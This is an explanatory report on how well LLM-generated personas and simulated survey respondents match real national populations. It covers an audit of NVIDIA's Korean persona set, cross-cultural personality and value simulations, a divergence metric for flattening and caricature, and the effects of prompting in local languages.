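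Other combinations were close to official data. Older Korean women in the set tend to have names such as Young-ja and Soon-ja, and younger women names such as Yu-jin and Min-ji, much as in the Supreme Court's records. Marital status by sex was within three points of official figures, although a separate comparison in the audit puts the shortage of unmarried people at 9.3 points. NVIDIA used the court's name data to build the set, so the match in names mostly confirms that the set can preserve a relationship NVIDIA deliberately sampled.

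A good ratio can also hide a large error. The link between sex, age and being in the labour force passed easily, with a V of 0.420 against 0.386. But only 44 per cent of the simulated men aged 60 and over were working or looking for work, against 58 per cent of real ones. V measures the strength of a link but not its direction, so errors in different age groups can cancel out. A developer who wanted a typical Korean patient in his sixties would too often get a man who had already retired.

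Bae can't tell where the errors come from. NVIDIA may have intended some of the flattening, or the sampling software's default settings or the language model may have caused it. NVIDIA would have to publish more about the statistical model to settle this.

### The missing conscripts

Military service is the clearest example, because nearly everyone in South Korea knows that the country conscripts young men. Bae estimates from official counts of male residents and recruits that 26 to 29 per cent of men aged 19 to 22 are on active duty at any one time. The higher figure includes men who do public service instead of joining the armed forces.

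Among the simulated men aged 19 to 25, 1.1 per cent are on active duty. The real figure covers a different age band, which exaggerates the gap because many men have finished their service by 23. But even if no real man aged 23 to 25 were serving, the real share for ages 19 to 25 would be about 15 per cent, assuming equal numbers of men at each age. That is still 13 times the simulated share.

The age pattern is also backwards. The share on active duty rises to 1.7 per cent at ages 31 to 35, so a simulated man in his early thirties is more likely to be serving than one of student age.

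These low, flat figures look like those for career soldiers, who make up at most about 1 per cent of Korean men. Korea's employment statistics leave soldiers out, and NVIDIA describes soldiers as about 1 per cent of the employed people in its set. So the developers may have treated soldiering as an ordinary job and missed the conscripts. Bae does not make this claim, and the published material isn't enough to confirm it.

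Better sampling would fix only part of the problem. The profile has a single yes-or-no field for military status, while Korea distinguishes six statuses, including reservist, exempt and not yet served. About 60 per cent of Korean men in their thirties are reservists, and the field gives them the same value as men who never served. Accurate census data can't restore these distinctions, because whoever designs the form decides which facts it can record.

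### Seven countries, seven yardsticks

Bae also compared the simulated share of women in each occupation with official figures for six more countries, and flagged a group when the simulated share was less than 0.8 times or more than 1.25 times the official share.

| Country | Groups flagged | Largest gap in the share of women | Official figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 4 of 9 | Machine operators and drivers, +19.6 points | 2025 |
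| United States | 5 of 10 | Construction labourers, +46.5 points | 2024 |
| Japan | 2 of 7 | Agriculture and forestry, +14.6 points | 2024 |
| India | 4 of 8 | Service and sales, +44.1 points | 2023–24 |
| Brazil | 1 of 6 | Construction trades, +6.2 points | 2018 |
| Singapore | 4 of 7 | Service and sales, −29.3 points | 2024 |
| France | 0 of 6 | Artisans, −5.9 points | 2025 |

The counts don't support a ranking of the profiles by country, even though the French set appears best and the American set worst. The French set has only eight occupation labels, which Bae compared with six broad groups, and broad groups hide errors. When Bae merged the Korean occupations into six groups, the count fell from four of nine to two of six. The Japanese comparison uses industries instead of occupations, so an office worker at a building firm counts under construction. For India, switching to the 2011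 census, which NVIDIA cites as its source, raised the count from four to seven.

The individual gaps are more informative. Women make up about 4 per cent of construction labourers in the American survey and about half in the profiles, a gap that no choice of categories can explain. Bae, a Korean researcher, treats the other six comparisons as a trial of the method and recommends audits by people from the countries they cover.

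The gaps that NVIDIA discloses also differ by country. In *Nemotron-Personas-USA-Extended* (2025), occupation doesn't depend on postcode once education, age and sex are fixed. *Nemotron-Personas-Japan-Extended* has a stranger assumption, that occupation doesn't depend on education once prefecture and sex are fixed. If the sampler works as described, a Japanese doctor is no more likely to have a degree than a shop assistant of the same sex in the same prefecture. *Nemotron-Personas-Singapore-Extended* (2026) has a similar assumption that also takes age into account. A developer who has checked one country's set can't assume that another has the same faults.

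The evidence is too thin to tell whether statistics bring the profiles closer to real populations than web-derived collections such as Persona Hub are. On Bae's measure, Persona Hub had a ratio of 0.35 for sex and occupation, lower than the Korean set's 0.58. But both attributes were clear in only 1,591 of the million profiles examined, and Bae compared them with US figures although Persona Hub doesn't claim to represent Americans.

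### Which Koreans count as the population?

Official statistics are not a single fixed target either. Song and Hong examined the same million profiles but looked at sex, age group and province together. NVIDIA does not report assuming that these three traits are independent. Song and Hong divided the adults into 204 groups, such as women aged 70 and over in Seoul. They measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in the groups' shares between the profiles and the official statistics. It is also the largest possible error in the share of any combination of these groups.

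The distance between the profiles and the register of residents for April 2026, the month NVIDIA released the set, was 1.81 percentage points. The distance between the same profiles and Korean nationals in the 2024 census was 0.56 points. The register lists citizens at their official address, including those studying or working abroad, whereas the census counts people where they usually live.

The distance also depended on the date of the register, and was only 0.75 points against the one for January 2025. South Korea is ageing quickly, and people aged 70 and over rose from 15.2 to 16.3 per cent of registered adults in the following 15 months. They make up 15.2 per cent of the profiles. Most of the difference from the newer figures comes from their later date, but someone who used only those figures might conclude that the model underrepresents old people in Seoul.

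These distances are small. If the profiles matched the April 2026 register's totals for sex, age and province but had no connection between the three, they would be 5.2 points from the register. After Song and Hong reweighted the profiles to match the current totals, the distance was 0.73 points. The profiles therefore preserve this joint distribution well, and anyone using them in a survey can update the weights.

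A newer census or new weights would not correct the mismatch in occupations. Bae repeated that comparison with official figures from 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the gaps changed by at most 2.9 points, while the gap for machine operators and drivers is nearly 20. Weighting by sex, age and province also does not change each person's job or military record.

The profiles most closely match Korean nationals in the census, a population that excludes 1.9 million adult foreign residents. A nurse in Korea will treat some of these residents, so for training, a hospital should probably prefer the population that includes them, even though the profiles fit it less well, at 1.42 points.

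### What an error does to a life story

For a single character, a wrong joint distribution may do no harm. A Korean woman who drives a lorry is unusual but possible, and a teacher may have good reasons to choose her. The errors matter more when software draws dozens of patients at random, or when a developer filters for a narrow type. Bae found 89,215 profiles in groups of fewer than five people who share the same sex, age band, province, education and occupation. A developer who filters for one of these groups gets only what the model invented for those few people.

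Military service is different because the missing information is in the individual profile. An invented patient, Park Jun-ho, is 24, studies engineering in Daegu and has "not on active duty" in his military field. That is probably correct, but a real man of his age may have finished his service, be waiting to be called up or be exempt on medical grounds. Each of these gives him a different recent past, and an exemption might be the most important fact in his medical history. The profile doesn't show which applies, so the language model either guesses or takes him straight from school to university.

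The later stages can make such a gap harder to notice. Meyer and Corneil instruct the language model to keep every detail consistent with the basic record. If the record lists a 33-year-old man as an active soldier, the model can easily write a story that reads well by making him a career sergeant. Each story will also read well if the records list nearly every 21-year-old man as a civilian. A Korean teacher who read twenty of these might start to wonder why none of the young men was in the army.

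## Does naming a country make a model answer as people there do?

A model may not answer as a real person from a country would, even if every field in the profile it plays is correct. Researchers usually test this with questionnaires, because survey organisations have already asked real people in many countries the same questions. For example, researchers have a model answer as several hundred Kenyans, then compare the spread of its answers with the spread among real respondents in Kenya.

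Naming a country changes a model's answers, often in the right direction, but the size of the change is much less reliable. Depending on the prompt, simulated countries can differ from one another far too much or hardly at all.

### Americans and Koreans in 2023

One of the earliest favourable results dates from August 2023. In *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2025) told GPT-4 to play an adult from the United States or South Korea. GPT-4 then took a ten-question personality test 1,000 times per country, with two questions for each of the Big Five traits. It answered in English when playing an American and in Korean when playing a South Korean.

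In earlier studies with people, Koreans scored lower than Americans on all five traits (counting emotional stability rather than its opposite, neuroticism). GPT-4 reproduced all five differences, but its predecessor, GPT-3.5, did not. In the table, the gap is the American average minus the Korean average, on a scale from 2 to 14. The spread is the standard deviation, which shows how much individual Americans differ.

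| Trait | Real gap | Simulated gap | Real spread | Simulated spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.44 | 2.90 | 0.99 |
| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 0.74 | 2.22 | 0.74 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.38 | 1.00 | 2.64 | 0.75 |
| Emotional stability | 1.30 | 0.54 | 2.84 | 0.81 |
| Openness | 2.30 | 0.72 | 2.14 | 1.05 |

The simulated Americans are much too alike, with a spread between a quarter and a half of the real one. This distorts the comparison between countries, because psychologists usually divide a gap by the spread to get an effect size, called Cohen's d. For conscientiousness, d is 0.56 among real people and 1.10 in the simulation, so the difference seems to have doubled, although it shrank in points. Anyone who reads only the effect sizes would conclude that GPT-4 exaggerated most of the differences, but four of the five gaps were smaller in points than the real ones.

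The five successes are also less impressive than they seem, because all the differences are in the same direction. A model that gave Koreans lower marks for every desirable trait would get all five right. When both groups answered in English, the gap in conscientiousness fell to 0.14 points, so most of the original gap came from the language of the questionnaire.

Niszczota and colleagues think GPT-4 learned the differences from text written by and about people in the two countries. They doubt it relied on stereotypes, since national stereotypes are often wrong and so would not reproduce real patterns. But psychologists had published these comparisons years earlier, so the results may have been in GPT-4's training data. A country that few psychologists have studied would be a harder test.

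### Games in six small societies

In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) simulated members of six small-scale societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Aché of Paraguay and the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon. Their software searched the web for each society and passed the most relevant passages to GPT-4, which wrote a cultural profile. GPT-3.5 then played a representative member of the society in economic games, with 100 runs of each decision.

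In the dictator game, a player receives money worth a day's work and decides how much to give to a stranger from the same society. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can refuse the offer, leaving both with nothing. Field researchers have run one or both games in five of the six societies.

The simulated societies differed from one another, partly in the expected ways. The Machiguenga character agreed to give nothing in 20 of 100 runs of the dictator game, and the Aché character in only 3. This fits anthropologists' reports that the Machiguenga cooperate mainly within the family and the Aché share meat among all households. But González Bonorino and colleagues know of no dictator game played with either people, so the results match only descriptions of the two societies, and the profiles also contain such descriptions.

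The results are weaker where data from real games exist. In the ultimatum game, most of the simulated societies favoured offering 60 per cent of the money, more than the real ones usually offered. The simulated players also often refused offers, while real Aché and Tsimané players refused none. The simulated Hadza made generous offers, but real Hadza, despite their strong ethic of sharing, most commonly gave between nothing and a tenth of the money in the dictator game.

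González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that the many refusals might reflect changes since the field studies, such as more contact with markets. Only new field experiments could settle that. They also acknowledge that people from WEIRD societies wrote most of their sources, which included Wikipedia and *National Geographic*. A simpler explanation for the Hadza result is that an encyclopedia article describes a society's values, and the model acts on those values more consistently than the society's members do. A trainer who writes "family comes first" in a patient's profile could have the same problem.

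### Six nations built from one theory

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on dimensions such as power distance, or how readily people accept unequal power. The scores are popular for setting up simulated people because they reduce a country to a few numbers.

In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) tested 36 models. Each model played 300 employees over six working days and, at the end of each day, rated each employee's engagement, creativity, trust in the team and sense that it was safe to take risks with colleagues. Vaid and Whillans then adjusted the employees' personality traits to suit six nations, using Hofstede's work as a guide, and ran the simulation again. The differences between the nations matched the directions expected from Hofstede's work in up to 75 per cent of cases.

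This is hardly independent evidence about employees in those nations, because the same theory supplied both the traits and the right answers. Suppose the theory implies that employees in a certain country feel less safe speaking up. The researchers make the simulated employees more anxious, they report feeling less safe, and the result counts as a match, even if real employees in that country speak up all the time.

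The prompt in the main test also included each employee's usual level of all four feelings, which Vaid and Whillans had calculated from the traits. If the prompts in the national versions included these levels too, the model only had to repeat a difference it had been given.

The result does show whether a model's answers reflect a difference in its instructions, and some models' answers don't. Answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B barely differed across the six nations, while those from the much smaller Gemma 3 4B differed strongly. But the best result was 75 per cent of the directions right, and guessing would get half of them right.

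A better design compares the simulated people with real ones. *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (2026) also uses Hofstede's scores to set up its characters, but it checks their emotions against those of people who took part in the same experiment. If the theory is wrong about a country, the simulated emotions will match the real ones poorly there.

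The main test by Vaid and Whillans also shows why getting the direction right isn't enough. On average, the models got it right for 84 per cent of the links between personality and feelings at work. But a day's events had much too little effect on how the simulated employees felt. The correlations were around 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in published research on people. Vaid and Whillans attribute this partly to having chosen feelings that are fairly stable from day to day. A simulated patient with the same weakness would become only slightly calmer after good news and only slightly more worried after bad news, however good or bad the news was.

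### Measuring flattening and caricature

Simulated countries can differ from one another too little (flattening) or too much (caricature). Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, proposed a single number that distinguishes between the two. It starts with cultural divergence (CD), which measures how far each country's answers are from the average of all the countries:

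CD = average of D(country's answers, cross-country average), over all countries and questions

D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how different two sets of proportions are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all:

D(p, r) = H(m) − (H(p) + H(r)) / 2

Here m is the midpoint between p and r, and H is entropy, which measures how mixed the answers are. For a yes-or-no question, H is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people split evenly.

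Suppose 80 per cent of people in one country say yes to a question and 20 per cent in another. The cross-country average is 50 per cent, and the midpoint between the first country and that average is 65 per cent. So for the first country

D = H(65%) − (H(80%) + H(50%)) / 2 = 0.934 − (0.722 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.073

The second country's percentages are reversed, so its value is the same and CD is also 0.073. If a simulation gives 60 and 40 per cent instead, CD is about 0.0073.

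Cultural Divergence Preservation (CDP) is the simulated value divided by the human one:

CDP = CD(simulated) / CD(human) = 0.0073 / 0.073 ≈ 10%

A CDP below 100 per cent means flattening, and one above that means caricature. Divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap between countries, at least for moderate gaps, so a CDP of 25 per cent corresponds to differences about half the real size, and one of 400 per cent to differences about twice the real size. In this example the gap fell from 60 points to 20, a third of its real size, but CDP is only a tenth.

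Chae and colleagues checked this behaviour by altering real survey answers. When they moved every country a fifth of the way towards the average, 62 per cent of the divergence in the World Values Survey remained, close to the 64 per cent that the square rule predicts. When they increased the differences between countries by 50 per cent, CDP rose to 254 per cent.

### More detail, less country

The team then tested three ways of writing a persona prompt. Each of four models simulated 300 people per country, who answered six questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as abortion, national pride and trust in others, and 50 questions about personality. The team used the survey questions for Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States, and the personality questions only for Argentina, Australia and India.

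| Prompt | What the model receives | CDP |
|---|---|---|
| Country label | "An average human being" who was born in the country and lives there | 184–501% |
| PersonaHub-style | A one-line description from Persona Hub, assigned to the country and expanded into a short character sketch | 44–99% |
| DeepPersona-style | A list of about 30 attributes, such as education, religion, politics, health and hobbies, plus the country | 14–59% |

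The label alone always produced caricature, with differences between countries about 1.4 to 2.2 times their real size by the square rule. The most detailed profiles always produced the strongest flattening, with differences about 40 to 80 per cent of their real size by the same rule.

The caricature may come partly from too little variety within each country. With the label alone, all 300 simulated Kenyans have the same instructions, which describe an average person. If 60 per cent of real people say yes in one country and 40 per cent in another, a model that always gives each country's majority answer will have everyone in the first country say yes and everyone in the second say no. The majority is right in both countries, but CD is more than 40 times the real value. Chae and colleagues do not test this explanation, though it would fit the small spread among GPT-4's Americans and Koreans.

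The detailed profiles have a different problem. The software draws their attributes from the same fixed list for every country, so a simulated Kenyan is as likely to be religious, or to lean left, as a simulated Australian. The model reads the person's religion and politics before it answers a question about abortion. If it uses those details, as it should, its answers for the two countries will be similar, and little besides the country's name can make them differ.

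Chae and colleagues acknowledge that this sampling method may explain part of the flattening, so we shouldn't conclude that detail itself removes culture. PersonaFactory had a similar problem when its developers drew occupations independently of region. The obvious next test is to draw religion, politics and education at each country's own rates. Until someone runs it, we can't tell how much flattening the models would add to a well-sampled set of profiles.

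### How a flattened simulation can score best

By ordinary measures of accuracy, the detailed profiles usually won. These measures compare each simulated country with the same real country and ignore the differences between countries. One of them uses the same divergence D, and the detailed profiles had the lowest error on it in six of eight combinations of model and questionnaire. The results for Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the four models, on the World Values Survey are typical:

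| Prompt | Error against real countries (lower is better) | CDP (100% is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Country label | 0.247 | 439% |
| PersonaHub-style | 0.123 | 61% |
| DeepPersona-style | 0.085 | 27% |

This is possible because the real countries' answers to these questions differ little compared with the size of the models' errors. A simulation that gave the exact cross-country average as its answer for every country would have an error of only 0.022. The median error of the actual simulations was 0.235, more than ten times as large. A method can therefore greatly improve its score by fixing errors common to all the countries, even if it erases the differences between them.

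A trainer who only wants a believable character might accept that tradeoff, but it would defeat the purpose of teaching students how patients in Kenya and Germany differ.

CDP can also mislead on its own. Gemma 3 4B with PersonaHub-style profiles had the best CDP in the whole comparison, 99 per cent, on the World Values Survey. The amount of difference was right, but the answers were mostly wrong, with an error of 0.331, nearly four times that of Qwen's flattened profiles.

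CDP also would not show that two countries had swapped places. If the simulation in the earlier example gave 20 per cent for the first country and 80 per cent for the second, each would be as far from the average as before, and CDP would be a perfect 100 per cent. Chae and colleagues recommend checking separately whether the simulated countries are in the right order.

The survey answers also reflect more than culture, because translation, the year of the survey and who agreed to take part all affect them. The four models, including the old Llama 2 13B, are all publicly downloadable, and all the prompts were in English. The percentages might be quite different for the best models of 2026.

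### People and characters from Bangladesh

Surveys with fixed answers also don't show how a simulated person explains themselves, which matters more in a conversation. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) compared written answers from people in Bangladesh with answers from seven models. The models played characters from the groups these people identified with, such as women, Buddhists or supporters of one of the two main parties. The prompts gave little more than the group and the country.

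A sociologist prepared 100 questions on subjects such as the 1971 Liberation War, land disputes, women's work and the uprising of July 2024. Three Bangladeshi annotators judged whether each answer, from a person or a model, explained the matter fully. About 87 per cent of the human answers passed. Among the models, GPT-5 had the highest pass rate, at 61.7 per cent, and AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large had the lowest, at 37.3 per cent.

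Prama and colleagues call this accuracy, but it measures how complete an answer seemed to the annotators, not whether the simulated Buddhists held the opinions that Buddhists in Bangladesh hold. A real person who answered a question about the constitution with a shrug would presumably have failed, even though some people would respond that way.

Ratings of the characters are more relevant to training. On a seven-point scale, the human answers scored 6.21 for credibility, GPT-5's scored 5.48 and Grok 3's scored 4.90. The models' answers were also more cheerful, with more words like "harmony" and "support" and fewer like "violence" and "corruption". In a practice conversation about political violence, such a character would show less anger or fear than many real people.

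The gaps were uneven. Jamba's answers passed only 25 per cent of the time for a supporter of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party and 26.7 per cent for a Buddhist, while no group of real people fell below 75 per cent. The models also did consistently worse with the female character. Prama and colleagues caution that the question set was small and the annotators may have been biased.

Part of the problem is probably missing knowledge, which naming a country can't supply. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested models on the culture of the Igbo, a people of south-eastern Nigeria, with and without ten different personas. The personas changed the accuracy of the frontier models by at most 0.8 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 8 to 13 points with every persona, and the professor persona helped most. That gain looks like the effect of an instruction to answer carefully,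 since being a professor doesn't imply knowing about the Igbo.

### Giving the model norms and situations

If naming a country is not enough, developers can add information about how people there behave. *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (Dey, Khanter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called *CulturalPersonas*, based on 30 academic texts for each of six countries: Brazil, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United States. GPT-4o drew ten social norms per country from these texts and turned them into everyday situations, with 3,000 questions in all. In one situation, a Brazilian footballer misses a crucial shot and faces the team afterwards. Two people raised in each country checked the norms and a sample of the questions.

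Three small models then answered as someone born and raised in the country who practises two of its norms. Dey and colleagues worked out the personality traits implied by the answers and compared them with questionnaire results from real people in each country. These traits matched the human results more closely than traits measured with existing personality tests did. The gap was 12 to 34 per cent smaller on multiple-choice questions, depending on the country and the existing test, but only 4 to 17 per cent smaller when the models wrote their own answers.

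When Dey and colleagues removed both the country's name and its norms from the prompt, the fit got worse, with the distance for Brazil rising by 31 per cent on average. So cultural information does help, but the result doesn't show what effect the name alone would have had.

The comparison is also flawed because the human results come from a different kind of question. People rated statements about themselves, such as whether they talk a lot, and were not asked what they would do in a situation like missing a shot in Rio. Real Brazilians might show a different mix of traits if they answered the football questions. The Saudi results come from only 98 people.

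One example shows how hard it is to judge success. When asked how to respond after upsetting a colleague in Japan, GPT-4o-mini apologised in every version, but it added a deep bow only with the *CulturalPersonas* question. Dey and colleagues count this as the most culturally appropriate answer, and it may well be, but a simulation in which every Japanese colleague bowed deeply after every mistake would be a caricature. Checking for this would require counting how often real colleagues bow that way.

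### Stronger models in 2026

Many of these models are small or old, so newer ones might do better. The most favourable recent evidence comes from the European Union. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compares real and simulated averages for the 27 member states, with the country given as one item in each profile. Claude reproduced a substantial part of the variation between countries on one of the three outcomes, although its average was too low. Correlating real and simulated country averages would reveal whether two countries had swapped places, so it complements CDP well. But a lot of training text covers EU countries, and the result may not hold for less documented places.

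Tests with a wider range of countries are less encouraging. The review *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues compared simulated answers with the Global Preference Survey. The simulation agreed with human data on 77.8 per cent of the links with demographic traits, but on only 48.1 per cent of those with cultural dimensions. *When Synthetic Users Fail*, by a different team (Chen and Zhu, 2026), compared models with simple statistical methods trained on some real survey answers. On the World Values Survey, every model predicted individual answers much less well than the best of these methods. The models also produced differences between groups that don't exist among real people.

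Giving a character a more detailed set of values doesn't reliably fix this. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes characters whose values came from World Values Survey respondents in eight cultural regions. The characters discussed topics such as work and education, and in nearly half of the cases they failed to show their assigned values from the start. A teacher who writes a traditional patient could therefore get a fairly liberal one.

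### Which people in the country?

People within a country also disagree. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) reports that demographic groups within a culture differed almost as much on a values questionnaire as whole cultures did, with average differences of 0.306 and 0.354. The simulated groups varied less than the real ones, and the models' answers resembled some groups more than others.

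Stronger models have this problem even in North America, where they have plenty of data. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) tested three leading models against ten large surveys from the United States and Canada. The models answered as groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Using the survey's average answer for every group would have been more accurate.

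That average flattens the groups completely, with a CDP of zero, but it still did better than the models because the differences the models added were often wrong. Depending on the topic, the models made the groups too similar or too different, and they rarely identified which groups differ most. Two models could also misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question.

Polling by the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, shows a similar pattern. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that simulated Americans tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. Both errors are to be expected if a model gives most members of a group the same answer. A companion article, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), reports that the errors were especially large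 for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

Ratto's models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions they also erased real differences in whether people could get the services they needed. A simulated patient on a low income might therefore say she can see a doctor as easily as a well-paid patient can, and the student would have no reason to ask why she had waited so long to come.

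## Does using the local language make a simulated person more realistic?

Chae and colleagues simulated Kenyans and Argentines entirely in English. A nurse in Oaxaca will speak Spanish with most of her patients, so a simulator for her school has to work in Spanish whether or not that makes the simulated patients more realistic.

There is good reason to expect the local language to make a simulated person more realistic. Most people who write in Korean grew up in Korea, so a model that writes Korean draws largely on text by Koreans. When it writes about Koreans in English, it draws partly on what foreigners say about them. Some results fit this idea. GPT-4's simulated Koreans and Americans differed much less in conscientiousness when both groups answered in English. In *CulturALL* (2026), which tests models on tasks set in particular cultures, models were about 8 percentage points less accurate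 on English translations than on the original questions.

The rival view is that the model becomes less capable, because it has learned from much less text in most languages other than English. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compared performance on multi-turn tasks in English and 29 other languages. Scores in the median language were 10 per cent below those in English, and in Irish the median model scored only 58 per cent as high as in English. A model that loses track of its profile or misses a hint may appear to be following a different custom.

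Translation can also change a question's meaning. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), the World Values Survey asks about "having casual sex" in English, but about sex outside marriage in the official Arabic version. A person or a model could reasonably answer the two differently. So when a model's answers change with the language, researchers can't tell whether it has become more realistic until they check whether its answers are closer to those of local people.

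### Persuasion in 15 countries

Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin made this check in *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model* (2024) with GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. They used an earlier experiment with 7,286 people in 14 European countries and Israel. Each person read a news article that predicted economic trouble. One version gave only the facts, and the others blamed political elites, immigrants or both. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with five statements about whether the article had persuaded them or made them want to act.

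Kwok and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 each participant's demographic details and feelings of deprivation, then the same article and statements. They fitted the same statistical model to the real and simulated ratings to estimate, for example, how much more or less persuadable each country's people are than average. They then counted how often the real and simulated estimates had the same sign, which would happen about 50 per cent of the time by guessing.

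With English prompts that left out the country, the signs of the real and simulated differences agreed 51 per cent of the time. Naming the country raised this to 70 per cent. This measure ignores the size of the differences, and the simulated ones were often far too small. Real Greeks were 1.11 points more persuadable than average, but simulated Greeks were only 0.22 points more persuadable. Real Swedes were 0.78 points less persuadable than average, but simulated Swedes were only 0.04 points less persuadable.

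The team then kept the country in the prompt and translated everything into each participant's native language. Agreement on country differences fell and was no longer reliably better than chance. Two further tests help explain why. Results were also poor when the researchers assigned a random language to each country, but they were about as good as in English when the researchers assigned a random language to each participant.

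This suggests that each language shifted the ratings by a different amount. These shifts roughly cancel out if people from every country receive a mixture of languages, but they look like national differences if everyone from one country receives the same language. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the language "makes a difference, but not the correct difference".

In a separate test, GPT-3.5 simulated participants of all 15 nationalities in one language at a time, and it did worst in Greek and Hebrew. It reproduced country differences in every language, but in those two it didn't reliably reproduce how blame and deprivation affected people. Because this result covers participants of every nationality, it probably reflects GPT-3.5's command of the two languages more than how it portrays Greeks and Israelis. Greek and Hebrew were also the only two of the 12 languages not written in the Latin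 alphabet. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a recent GPT model was still 5.3 points less accurate on reasoning questions in Greek than in German.

### Do newer models do better?

*LLMs and Cultural Values* repeated the comparison with ten models, 11 languages and 63 survey questions. Changing the language altered the answers about as much as naming a nationality did, but naming the nationality brought them closer to people's real answers. For individualism, one of Hofstede's dimensions, the average correlation with human scores across countries was 0.36 with the local language alone and 0.78 with an English prompt that named the nationality. Naming the nationality in a local-language prompt gave 0.59, and across all the questions this combination was no better than English with a nationality.

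Stronger models seem to benefit a little from using the local language. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models estimated how acceptable people in 90 societies find behaviours such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various situations. More than 25,000 people had rated the same situations.

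When tested in English, the models gave estimates that varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. Repeating part of the test in local languages, for 16 societies and 30 situations, removed 22 to 69 per cent of this shortfall, depending on the model. It also raised the average correlation with real differences by a modest 0.04 to 0.12.

However, larger differences between simulated societies were not always more accurate. When Eriksson and colleagues combined four societies with four languages, the larger differences matched the real ones better than the English results did in two models, but not in the other two. They also compared Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where the survey had used the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the real difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic. Using Spanish would presumably not be enough to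 make a simulated patient realistically Mexican either.

In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), however, nearly all of the 26 models tested matched local values less well in Arabic, Persian or Turkish than in English, including models specialised in Arabic. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was weaker language skills or weaker cultural understanding. For depression symptoms, *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) found no significant overall gain from using local languages.

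### Bargaining in three Indian languages

Questionnaires collect one answer at a time. In a negotiation, which is a common training exercise, a small early difference can change everything that follows. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate with each other in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. They used GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all fairly old by now. Each ordered pair of different models played each of three games 30 times per language, for a total of 4,320 games.

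Their version of the ultimatum game let the players bargain before one of them accepted or refused the split. In the buy-sell game, the price determined how the buyer and seller split 20 units of gain. In the exchange game, the players traded two kinds of resources.

| Language | Ultimatum: acceptance | Ultimatum: first offer | Buy-sell: seller's gain | Exchange: items traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
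| English | 93.1% | 43.3 | 7.1 | 16.1 |
| Hindi | 88.3% | 45.1 | 8.2 | 18.7 |
| Punjabi | 86.7% | 38.0 | 8.2 | 18.6 |
| Gujarati | 84.4% | 43.2 | 7.9 | 18.8 |

The lower acceptance in Punjabi and Gujarati was statistically significant, as was the low first offer in Punjabi. All three Indian languages led to longer ultimatum games and more trading. But neither the seller's gain in the buy-sell game nor the final payoffs in the exchange game differed significantly between languages.

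Part of the contrast with English may come from the prompt. In the Indian-language games, the models received the instruction "You speak and bargain only in [language]. Negotiate accordingly." The English games had no such instruction, so anything all three Indian languages share, such as more trading, could come from being told to bargain. The instruction can't explain why first offers were lower in Punjabi than in Hindi. Sinha and colleagues also replayed the ultimatum game with reworded instructions, including some in the local script, and found much the same pattern.

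The study calls its language instructions personas, but it gave the models no characters to play, so it can't show whether language or character matters more. It does show that the choice of model can matter far more than the language. As the seller in English, GPT-4o took between 19.1 and 20.0 of the 20 units, while GPT-3.5 took less than one. The gap was smaller in Gujarati, but still at least 13 units. The averages for the four languages differ by only 1.1 units.

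### The same stubborn buyer in English and Korean

Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, did vary the character. Two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash, a recent Google model, haggled over 12 items from Craigslist, a US site for classified advertisements. The buyer was cooperative, neutral or headstrong, and the seller either needed cash quickly or did not. With two languages and three repetitions, this made 432 negotiations, of which 430 were usable. The team then repeated everything with Qwen3.7 Flash, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table shows how often the two sides reached a deal:

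| Buyer | Gemini, English | Gemini, Korean | Qwen, English | Qwen, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% | 48.6% | 63.9% |
| Neutral | 25.0% | 73.6% | 22.2% | 36.1% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% | 33.3% | 45.8% |
| All | 52.5% | 77.3% | 34.7% | 48.6% |

On average, the persona mattered more than the language. Switching from English to Korean raised the share of deals by 25 points with Gemini and 14 with Qwen, though the Qwen estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no effect. Averaged over both languages, the gap between the most and least successful personas was about 52 points with Gemini and 27 with Qwen. But the personas were fairly extreme, and milder ones would presumably have had less effect. With Gemini's neutral buyers, the share of deals differed by 49 points between the two languages.

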